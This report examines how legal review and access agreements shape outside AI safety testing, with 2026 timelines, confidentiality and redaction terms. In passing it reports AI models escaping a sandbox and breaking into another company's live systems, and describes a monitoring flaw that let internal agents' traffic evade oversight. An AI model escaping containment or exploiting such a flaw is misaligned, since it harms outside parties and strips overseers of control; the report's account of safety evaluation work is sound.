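# Legal and contractual review of outside AI safety work, and whether agreements can be settled before a crisis

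## What legal review decides in outside AI safety work

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (the developers), keep secret their unreleased models, how they trained them, and the records of their own safety tests. Many people outside those companies also work on AI safety, including at universities, in governments, and at external evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. Before any of them can examine an unreleased model, or a developer can build an outsider's safety method into its own systems, lawyers on each side usually have to approve terms. The terms settle what the outsider may see, do and publish, who owns the results, how both sides treat personal data, and who pays if something goes wrong. An access agreement is the contract or memorandum that records these terms,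 and legal review is the work of reaching one that both sides will sign.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies in other industries routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers, and penetration testers, who break into a company's computers at its request. AI developers that give outsiders access typically use one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, so an evaluator negotiating for the first time has little published precedent.

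### Four kinds of collaboration

Testing before release is the most familiar kind of outside safety work. The evaluator gets access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), usually through an API, which lets its software send requests to the model. It then runs its own tests and reports the results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that outside testers had worked with early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers also receive versions with fewer safeguards, or may read the model's raw written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each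 had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too little time to negotiate a contract, so the terms have to be settled before the model is ready for testing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically from the developer's own offices. It dates the first one to March 2026, when one person from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Demand for embedded assessments grew after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external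 testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had both arranged access for outside assessors, on rather different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks on site are not comparable to employee-like access. Readers can therefore infer very little about an assessor's access from the word "embedded", because the agreement sets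 the terms.

Government safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI. The two that matter most here are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers have largely worked with them by consent, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements as voluntary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) records that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A government test may look much like a private one, but the developer's lawyers are dealing with a public body that may hold classified knowledge the developer lacks and that is subject to its own public-records and secrecy laws.

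In the last kind, the developer takes in something from outside, such as code, a dataset or a way of testing. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a set of models anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst misuse the models could allow. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. Advice like this raises fairly few legal issues, but someone has to check the licences and history of outside code and data.

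Real projects can combine these kinds. Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI involves deep access to model internals, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he also welcomes the extra help (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Lawyers for such a project need to settle access and ownership together.

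### The legal instruments

Five types of document do most of the work.

| Instrument | What it binds | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Every user of a public product, on identical standard rules | Anything to do with unreleased models |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | The recipient, to keep defined information secret and use it only for a stated purpose | Whether the outsider gets access at all |
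| Services contract with work orders | Both sides, to general terms they negotiate once; each work order then fixes one job's scope, people and dates | Any job without a signed work order |
| Memorandum of understanding | Often nobody, since it records intentions; single clauses, such as secrecy, can still bind | An enforceable right to run a test |
| Research agreement with a government laboratory | A company and a public laboratory, on contributions, inventions and protection of company secrets | The details of each experiment, which need a separate plan |

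Terms of service matter even to researchers who sign no other agreement, because testing a model's safeguards can look just like abusing it. They also still apply to companies that have special arrangements. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards for a joint safety study. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic revoked a different OpenAI team's access, alleging a breach of its terms of service, according to the news story *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

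An NDA normally comes first, since the two sides can hardly discuss an unreleased model without one. It commits the evaluator to confidentiality but does not give it access to the model. Access comes from a further document, often a services contract. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the evaluator is the "Supplier" and the testing is "Services". These terms come from ordinary purchasing, where the customer expects to own what it pays for and to control what the supplier says publicly. An evaluator needs nearly the opposite on both points, so much of the negotiation consists of writing exceptions into a form designed for another purpose.

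### One request, from the safety team to signature

Suppose a researcher at a developer wants an outside evaluator to spend three weeks on site, checking whether an unreleased model deceives the people overseeing it. The sequence of reviews below is an inference from general corporate practice. Public documents confirm several of these reviews but not their order, and a company may run some of them at the same time.

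The request starts with the researcher's own managers, who can end it by declining to spare the staff it needs. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts among the things a host may have to provide. They expect the burden to fall on engineering, security, legal and management staff throughout the engagement.

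A commercial lawyer or purchasing manager then chooses the type of agreement and opens a file. Few people at this stage would refuse a safety test outright, but they can leave it waiting behind contracts that bring in revenue. For a model due out next month, that delay has the same effect as a refusal. A product manager can also object if the testing would delay a launch. All of this is inferred.

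Privacy reviewers check whether the evaluator will read anything about identifiable people. Logs of a model at work can contain customers' conversations, and internal message channels can contain employees'. A privacy lawyer can bar the material or insist that personal data be removed first. Charnock and colleagues warn that legal and other staff may have to find and redact personal data before they hand documents over, which can slow the evaluation. That any developer gives a privacy lawyer a formal veto is a guess.

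Intellectual property review covers what could leak and who will own what the evaluator produces. Counsel can narrow the test without cancelling it by refusing to release particular material, such as training methods. When a developer is adopting outside code or data, this review probably comes first, since an unsuitable licence can rule out adoption before anyone else needs to review it.

Security is the best-documented requirement. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says assessors must show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Under the agreement that Transluce describes, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A project can therefore lose the only person who knows how to run the test, even after both organisations have agreed to the work.

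Employment review matters mostly for embedded work, where outside evaluators sit at a developer's desks and use its laptops. Lawyers have to decide whether the law would treat these evaluators as the developer's staff, what employees may tell them, and how soon they may go to work for a competitor. OpenAI has published protocols on employee discussions and on "cool off" periods, so somebody there reviews these points. Again, we can only infer which department does it and whether that department can say no.

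Finally, an executive with authority to bind the company decides whether to sign. The evaluator has meanwhile been running a smaller version of the same process, and can also decline to sign. Its lawyers will look at editorial control, liability, payment and whether the developer will keep a copy of the evaluator's test questions. OpenAI addresses that last concern by offering zero data retention "where needed".

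Most of these people can stop the request, but almost none can approve it alone. In a hypothetical case where six reviewers each independently passed 90% of requests, only about 53% would reach signature (0.9^6). In practice, a reviewer is more likely to attach a condition than to refuse. But someone has to answer each condition, and an answer that satisfies the security reviewer may lead the privacy reviewer to reconsider the request.

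Some approvals are still needed after an agreement is signed. Under the Transluce agreement, the evaluators can ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to OpenAI's account of its earlier testing, the company also reviews and approves publications.

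### Why reviewers lean towards caution

If a secret leaks through an evaluator, investigators will find the agreement, the clause and the lawyer who approved it, but usually nobody learns when a lawyer's objections stop a test that would have found a serious flaw. A sensible lawyer will therefore ask for one more safeguard, even where the company as a whole would do better to run the test. This conclusion is inferred from incentives, not from data on how developers' lawyers behave.

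Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a project that Google supported, conclude that heightened sensitivity to risk has made developers conservative about outside access. They also cite research showing that access policies differ widely between companies, with some allowing almost no outside access to non-public models. If the danger alone determined these policies, developers with broadly similar secrets would presumably have more similar policies.

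METR's three weeks at Anthropic illustrate what can go undetected when an outside test doesn't happen. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, caused the monitoring system to misclassify internal agents' traffic, which could then evade monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If the paperwork for that pilot had failed, no one would have recorded the undetected flaw as a consequence of legal review. Sometimes the harm is visible. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily slowed model development, which greatly set back its research, though nobody can show that an earlier outside assessment would have prevented this.

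Developers still have good reasons to be cautious about outside access. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so careless sharing can end that protection. Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, tampering, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the job. Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on external access, describe how even modest access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, may let an evaluator work out the model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who serve several developers can unintentionally carry know-how between them. Customers whose conversations are in the logs also never agreed to be part of a safety study.

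Much of this is more a reason to set careful terms than to refuse. Working on site, on the developer's machines, removes some of the risk of sending credentials over the internet. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, make the fair point that embedded evaluators with strict enough limits on their next job could pose less danger to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave directly for a rival. However, such safeguards take time to negotiate.

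### Delay in a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise so quickly that months of ordinary progress take weeks or less. Contract review would not speed up to match, at least while people have to read and sign the contracts. If a month's progress took one week, an eight-week negotiation would span about eight months of ordinary progress, and the developer may have replaced the model in question, and used its successor to help build the next one, before the evaluator logs in. No acceleration on record is that fast yet. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that METR, using figures from a private Anthropic report, calculated that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models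 of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Leaks also do more damage when progress is fast. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. During a takeoff, a lawyer would have stronger reasons to insist on tight secrecy, even though the resulting delays would do the most harm then.

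## How long agreements take and what causes the delay

No complete, dated history of a single access agreement appears to be public. Announcements give a few dates, mostly from the end of the process. The time between a promise and a press release is longer than the legal review alone, because it also includes deciding what to test, setting up secure workspaces, choosing staff and any reconsideration by executives.

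### Six dates to record

Anyone who wants to know where the time goes can write down six dates:

- when the evaluator asked to run a particular test
- when one side sent a first draft of the agreement
- when the last person signed
- when the developer approved the evaluator's staff
- when those staff first used the model or opened a document
- when the results came out

Between the request and the first draft, the developer is mostly deciding whether it wants the test. The time from first draft to signature is the closest measure of how long legal review takes, although engineers and security staff also shape the terms. After the agreement is signed, the testers still need vetting, equipment and accounts. Lawyers are involved again before publication, when they check the report for secrets.

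The dates are useful only if both sides define them strictly. For example, a conversation at a conference doesn't count as a request, and access begins only when the account can reach the right model. It also helps to record who had the draft each day, because a draft that waits five weeks in one lawyer's inbox needs a different remedy from one that goes back and forth for five weeks over a single clause.

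### The agreements of autumn 2026

The best public cases start from two pledges made on the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay is dated only September, but Nolan (2026) reported it on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar pledge, which Mowshowitz also dates to 12 September.

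On 15 October, 33 days later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this access. On 5 November, day 54, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

OpenAI took longer. By 22 September it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It announced its four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Transluce dates its own announcement 13 November, so at least one agreement was complete by then. Transluce expected access to begin in early December, at least 80 days after the pledge. Its six weeks on site would then run to mid-January, and OpenAI can request redactions before the report is published.

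The table sets these two cases beside an earlier one, in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot.

| Date | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's four-company pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | 12 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 | None |
| Request | None found | None found | None found |
| First draft | None found | None found | None found |
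| Signature | None found | By 13 November | None found |
| Staff approval | None found | Required before access; no date found | None found |
| First access | By 15 October | Due in early December | Assessment began 16 February 2026 |
| Publication | 5 November | After the six weeks on site | By 20 May 2026 |

The date of a pledge is a poor substitute for the date of a request, because work can begin before the pledge. Apollo Research wrote on 29 September that it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it started well before Altman's pledge. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR's second risk assessment exercise ran from August to October 2026, so that also started before the pledges. Anthropic chose when to make its promise and could have begun talks with METR beforehand. Altman was answering a competitor, which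 probably gave OpenAI less time to prepare, and that alone might explain part of the difference between 33 days and 65.

The two intervals also ended in different kinds of agreement, with OpenAI's narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. On 16 November, the agreement on one of OpenAI's two planned assessments with METR was still preliminary. If the pledge is the standard, OpenAI had not met it after 65 days, and nobody outside the company can say how long meeting it would take.

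METR's pilot is the clearest example of how long publication can take after testing. The assessment window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lasted four weeks and closed on 16 March. The report was out by 20 May, about nine weeks later, so an evaluator who counted only the time before access would miss more than half of the project. After the window closed, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR also wrote the public report and sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication.

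### The lawyers' share

No public record found so far, including interviews, surveys and evaluators' accounts, shows how much of any of these intervals was due to the lawyers. The closest is an announcement by the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on structuring the four-company pilot, negotiating the agreements and launching the project. The announcement names the lawyers who led the work but gives no durations.

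Legal review's share of the delay would probably be hard to isolate even with better records, because people were apparently designing the process while they negotiated it. METR thanked the companies' staff for working on "a process with no established template and many moving parts", and OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Lawyers can hardly finish a clause on access before researchers and security staff have agreed what the evaluator needs to see, so some of the time spent on a draft goes to designing the test.

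In the Transluce timeline, if access began on 1 December, at least 18 of the 80 days since the pledge came after the two sides had agreed terms. Some of that time may have been spent approving staff, preparing devices and completing remaining legal work, such as personal confidentiality forms. The period also included the American Thanksgiving holiday.

### How the delay compares with the length of a test

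Whether a month or two matters depends on how long the evaluator will have with the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gathers the published figures on testing time. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person made spot checks and corrections, so a reader who needs an exact figure should check the developer's or evaluator's own report. The GPT models and o3 are OpenAI's, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

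| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
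| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The disclosed windows may not be typical, because many developers disclose none. METR has since published pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. If the two sides had started on a contract that day and taken 33 days, as Anthropic's did, the model would have been public before METR had access. OpenAI's 65 days are more than nine times as long as the window for GPT-4.5.

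Yet these tests took place, some at very short notice. Anthropic described the arrangements for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The evaluators probably already had terms in place, or needed only light ones. If so, the long delays mainly affect first agreements and new kinds of access, and an established tester running a familiar test may face little legal delay.

Such a tester can still run out of time before launch. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and a second version two days later. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 appears to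 reach that figure, and only if METR's access continued until release.

Embedded work lasts longer relative to the wait for an agreement. Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, so a 65-day wait is about half as long as the work. For Transluce, the wait is nearly twice as long as the six-week pilot, though the two organisations intend a deeper assessment in early 2027 and may be able to reuse some of the terms.

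### Law or willingness

The delay may come from something other than legal review, even if outsiders see only an unsigned agreement. An executive who doesn't want the test may leave the contract with the lawyers. An evaluator may have nobody free to do the work, or a security team may not yet have a safe way to give outsiders access.

In 2024, people argued publicly about why developers made little use of outside evaluators. METR's list of evaluation reports includes one on GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023, but the next one done in partnership with a developer, on GPT-4o, is from August 2024. Critics asked why Anthropic did not do more, and an Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation was yet able to carry out a strong audit. Someone from METR conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice, but thought the companies' willingness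 to share access and information was the bigger constraint. Another participant, who seemed to have inside knowledge of METR's early work with Anthropic, mostly blamed engineering, because Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models, but added that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Confidentiality came up as a limit on what METR could disclose about its work.

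Outside testing expanded over the next two years. The same list has three reports made in partnership with developers in 2024 and six in 2025. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 covering long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. A SecureBio staff member had said in the 2024 discussion that the organization wanted to test models before release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and now also works with Anthropic. In early 2026, four companies let METR use their most capable internal models. The September pledges followed the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

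Contract and trade secret law stayed much the same throughout. Evaluators became more capable, but the speed of the change after a public embarrassment suggests that companies could have granted more access earlier. The terms of METR's pilot suggest the same. Any company could leave silently until it approved the release of its information, and METR says its need for good working relationships influenced that choice. METR would have had little reason to offer this option if it had been sure the companies would stay.

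METR's dealings with two developers allow a rough comparison, since its lawyers and security practices were presumably much the same for both. It got employee-like access at Anthropic within about a month of the pledge, and a more limited arrangement at OpenAI after two months. METR already knew Anthropic well, having published four reviews or tests of the company's own safety work since October 2025. But it had also evaluated OpenAI's models for years, and in October 2026 it reported on a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Unfamiliarity is therefore a weak explanation for OpenAI's slower progress. A decision inside OpenAI about how much to share is a better one, unless METR lacked the people to do both jobs at once.

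That last possibility deserves some weight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the role Amodei gave it, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help, but new evaluators need time to train and to earn a developer's trust. Between 20 October and 5 November, METR published four pieces of work on Anthropic and OpenAI, a heavy load for specialists who are hard to replace.

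Security concerns are a weaker general explanation for the timing. On 31 August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The disclosure could have given a developer a reason to wait, but Anthropic announced METR's access 45 days later. Security concerns may still have slowed OpenAI, which was preparing for teams from several organisations.

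Events since the agreements were signed also count against a purely legal explanation. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a conclusion. Both sides had already announced the pilot, so an unfinished contract can't explain the limits. Reluctance or a real security concern could.

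An AI company's willingness probably decides whether an evaluator gets access and how much it sees. Legal and practical work then seems to add some weeks, even when the company is willing. Anthropic had volunteered and knew METR well, but it still took about a month to announce that access had begun. The same announcement described Anthropic's talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, as early discussions. Willingness can also speed up the legal work, because a determined executive can have the legal team review a contract first, though a lawyer's memo about leaks can weaken that determination.

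### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Repeat jobs would be the most useful way to check whether contracts cause the delay. If an evaluator has a signed agreement and the same team asks to run a similar test on the next model, most of the legal work is already done. A second job that starts within days would suggest that the contract delayed the first. If the second also takes two months to start, the delay has another cause that a better contract won't fix.

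A negotiation file could also show how the company responded each time the evaluator answered an objection. If its lawyers are really concerned about, say, the leak of training methods, a clause or a secure room that addresses the risk should satisfy them. A company that raises a new objection whenever the evaluator answers the last one probably doesn't want the test. Outsiders never see these files, but an evaluator could publish the sequence of objections without quoting confidential terms.

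Developers could compare how long they take to reach agreements with safety evaluators and with the contractors and cloud suppliers they already let near sensitive systems. Their legal departments know how long those agreements took. If a supplier with similar access signed in two weeks and an evaluator needed ten, legal requirements would not adequately explain the extra eight weeks. Evaluators should also publish the number of days when an agreement was ready but they had nobody to send.

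The cases in this section all ended in agreements, so they provide no evidence about requests abandoned during legal review. METR's silent exit option adds to this problem, because its report would not have mentioned a company that left the pilot. A survey asking evaluators about abandoned requests, including their dates and the last unresolved issue, would be more useful than a few more announcements of agreements.

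In early 2027, Transluce may provide some evidence on how long approvals take. It has promised to report what extra access it requested during the pilot, whether OpenAI approved each request, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. All of these requests come after the main agreement, so if Transluce also includes the date of each request and reply, readers can see how quickly OpenAI responds once a contract is in place.

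## Confidentiality, publication and access terms

Evaluators and developers mostly negotiate over what the evaluator may see and what it may tell the public. A developer that tightly controls publication can allow wider access. At Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had wider access than OpenAI appears to have offered anyone, but had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report.

Little of the contract wording is public. The best place to start is the excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 from its contracts with outside testers. For the 2026 agreements, readers mostly depend on summaries by the companies and evaluators that signed them.

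### What counts as confidential

The 2025 definition of confidential information covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator receives or comes across while doing the job, whether or not it was marked confidential. It also covers everything the evaluator produces (the "Supplier Work Product") and the terms of the agreement itself. The evaluator may use this information only to do the job for OpenAI. The exceptions are information that became public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that came from someone else who was free to share it.

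The excerpt on research publications makes unreleased models confidential, along with their outputs and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not made it available to the general public by the proposed date of publication. A launch can therefore remove this restriction from some results, but the rule applies separately to each version and snapshot.

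Suppose an evaluator tests an early checkpoint in March, a version without safeguards in April and the finished model in May, when it launches. If the evaluator wants to publish in June, this rule doesn't cover its results on the finished model. It would still need permission to publish its results on the other two versions, which OpenAI may never release. Those could well be the most important results, since testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them.

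Even results on the finished model count as work product under the general definition. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions from the confidentiality duty. It refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" where the others refer to a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different standard form. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that its own contract would contain all of them.

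The more generous excerpt also ends most secrecy duties two years after OpenAI discloses the information. Trade secrets are the exception, and the evaluator must protect them for as long as they remain trade secrets. Many findings would be mainly of historical interest after two years. The exception could also cover much of what an evaluator would want to discuss, such as training methods. An evaluator can't easily tell whether a fact is still a trade secret, so a cautious one will stay quiet.

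To keep these promises, an evaluator needs rules for its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, who developed it or when METR is testing it, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer's lawyer can check a system like this before agreeing to share anything, which probably makes the secrecy clause easier to settle.

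Internal rules help less with the ban on using information for any other purpose. A tester who learns at one company that models can recognise a certain kind of test can't forget this when designing tests for another. Commercial lawyers sometimes address this with a "residuals" clause, which lets people use general knowledge they remember. A developer worried about know-how reaching its rivals would probably resist such a clause.

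### Approval or review before publication

Under the 2025 publication excerpt, an evaluator must submit its work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing anything, so it can't publish if OpenAI doesn't reply. A right of review is weaker because the developer can comment on the draft or ask for cuts, but can't stop the evaluator from publishing once the review period ends. The difference matters most when a report would embarrass the developer, because an approval clause lets the developer block it by not replying.

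OpenAI says it requires approval to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. Both are sensible reasons, since an outsider can easily misread a company's internal data. But disputes about accuracy are often about interpretation, and a developer with a right of approval can withhold it until the evaluator changes its interpretation. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after its review, but such a list would not include any draft it refused to approve.

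In METR's four-company pilot, a company could keep non-public facts secret but couldn't edit METR's judgement. Each company also had leverage because it could withdraw from the pilot without public notice.

Under the arrangement announced in October 2026, Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

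The table compares the 2025 excerpts with the agreements of 2026.

| Agreement | Access | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator may reveal about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | By default, models meant for release; more where a test needs it | Written approval before any publication | Nothing without permission, since the terms are confidential |
| METR's four-company pilot | The companies' most capable internal models | Companies approve the release of non-public facts | No mention of a company that leaves early |
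| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | No veto, but a right to redact | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | Redactions; a special rule for what employees say | The conditions of the work, and the effect of redactions and refusals |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |
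| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | OpenAI's general protocols | No specific term found |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | OpenAI's general protocols; Goodfire will publish as it goes | No specific term found |

OpenAI's terms have changed a lot in a year, at least for embedded work. Transluce has editorial control over its report, which an evaluator did not have under the 2025 wording. But OpenAI may still use the older terms for ordinary testing before a launch, so evaluators shouldn't assume they will get the newer ones.

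### Redactions

METR describes Anthropic's redaction right as a right to remove any non-public information. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the right covers nearly all of the evidence. In practice, its use depends on Anthropic's restraint and on METR's freedom to tell readers about any redactions.

METR used that freedom in its November assessment. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

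Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to weigh it. Other experts might have reached a different view if they had seen it. Without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

Earlier in 2026 the roles were reversed, and METR reviewed a risk report written by Anthropic. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the report, which examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its overseers. Its public review discussed Anthropic's redactions and criticised parts of the company's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

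This kind of review lets the public compare the company's case with an informed critic's opinion, including on whether the hidden passages matter. It is also easier to negotiate, because the company already knows what the document contains. But the company chooses the argument, whereas an evaluator with direct access can look for problems that the report doesn't cover.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's summary of its agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but would be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding from inside a company will nearly always depend on something confidential, so OpenAI could almost always give a legitimate reason for a redaction. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions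 is probably the stronger protection.

The summaries of both the Apollo and Transluce agreements refer to OpenAI "requesting" redactions, but it's unclear whether the evaluator can refuse. Transluce can escalate a disagreement as far as the Safety and Security Committee, but it has not said who decides if the two sides still disagree, or whether it may publish in the meantime. A lawyer would want the contract to answer both questions.

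### Results on models that OpenAI keeps internal

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results on any such model, so its public report will cover only released models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

The committee has a formal oversight role, so the work could still influence OpenAI. But the public would learn nothing directly about the models that may be the most capable and that OpenAI's staff may already be using. Under the 2025 definition, results on a model version could have been published if that version had launched before the publication date. Transluce hasn't said whether its publication restriction works the same way.

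OpenAI has a commercial interest in such a rule, since rivals could learn from results on an internal model what is coming and how good it is. Protecting that interest does not require a total ban. METR's four-company report covered internal models, and its November assessment gave conclusions about AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. Evaluators can evidently publish judgements about internal systems without the details that would help a competitor.

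### Publication delays

Developers also want time to fix a problem before it becomes public. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors include this. OpenAI's November announcement includes a protocol on publication and responsible disclosure periods, under which OpenAI can request a delay.

The idea of delaying publication comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it. A delay makes sense for a weakness like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system, since an attacker or a misbehaving model could use the report to avoid detection. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's training rewards deception, because there may be no quick fix and the public might want to know while the company is still deciding whether to continue. Applying the same delay to every finding would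 either expose some weaknesses too early or hold back some warnings needlessly.

### What the evaluator may see

OpenAI's four agreements start from a defined scope. According to OpenAI's text, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research gets access for the first stage of its work to selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and researchers who can explain them. Transluce can read the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately). It can also run some of its own tests.

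METR's assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can follow up on what it finds. This freedom may be more useful than a longer list of documents. An evaluator that sees something odd can design an experiment to investigate it the next day, provided that the records and model versions it needs are already within scope.

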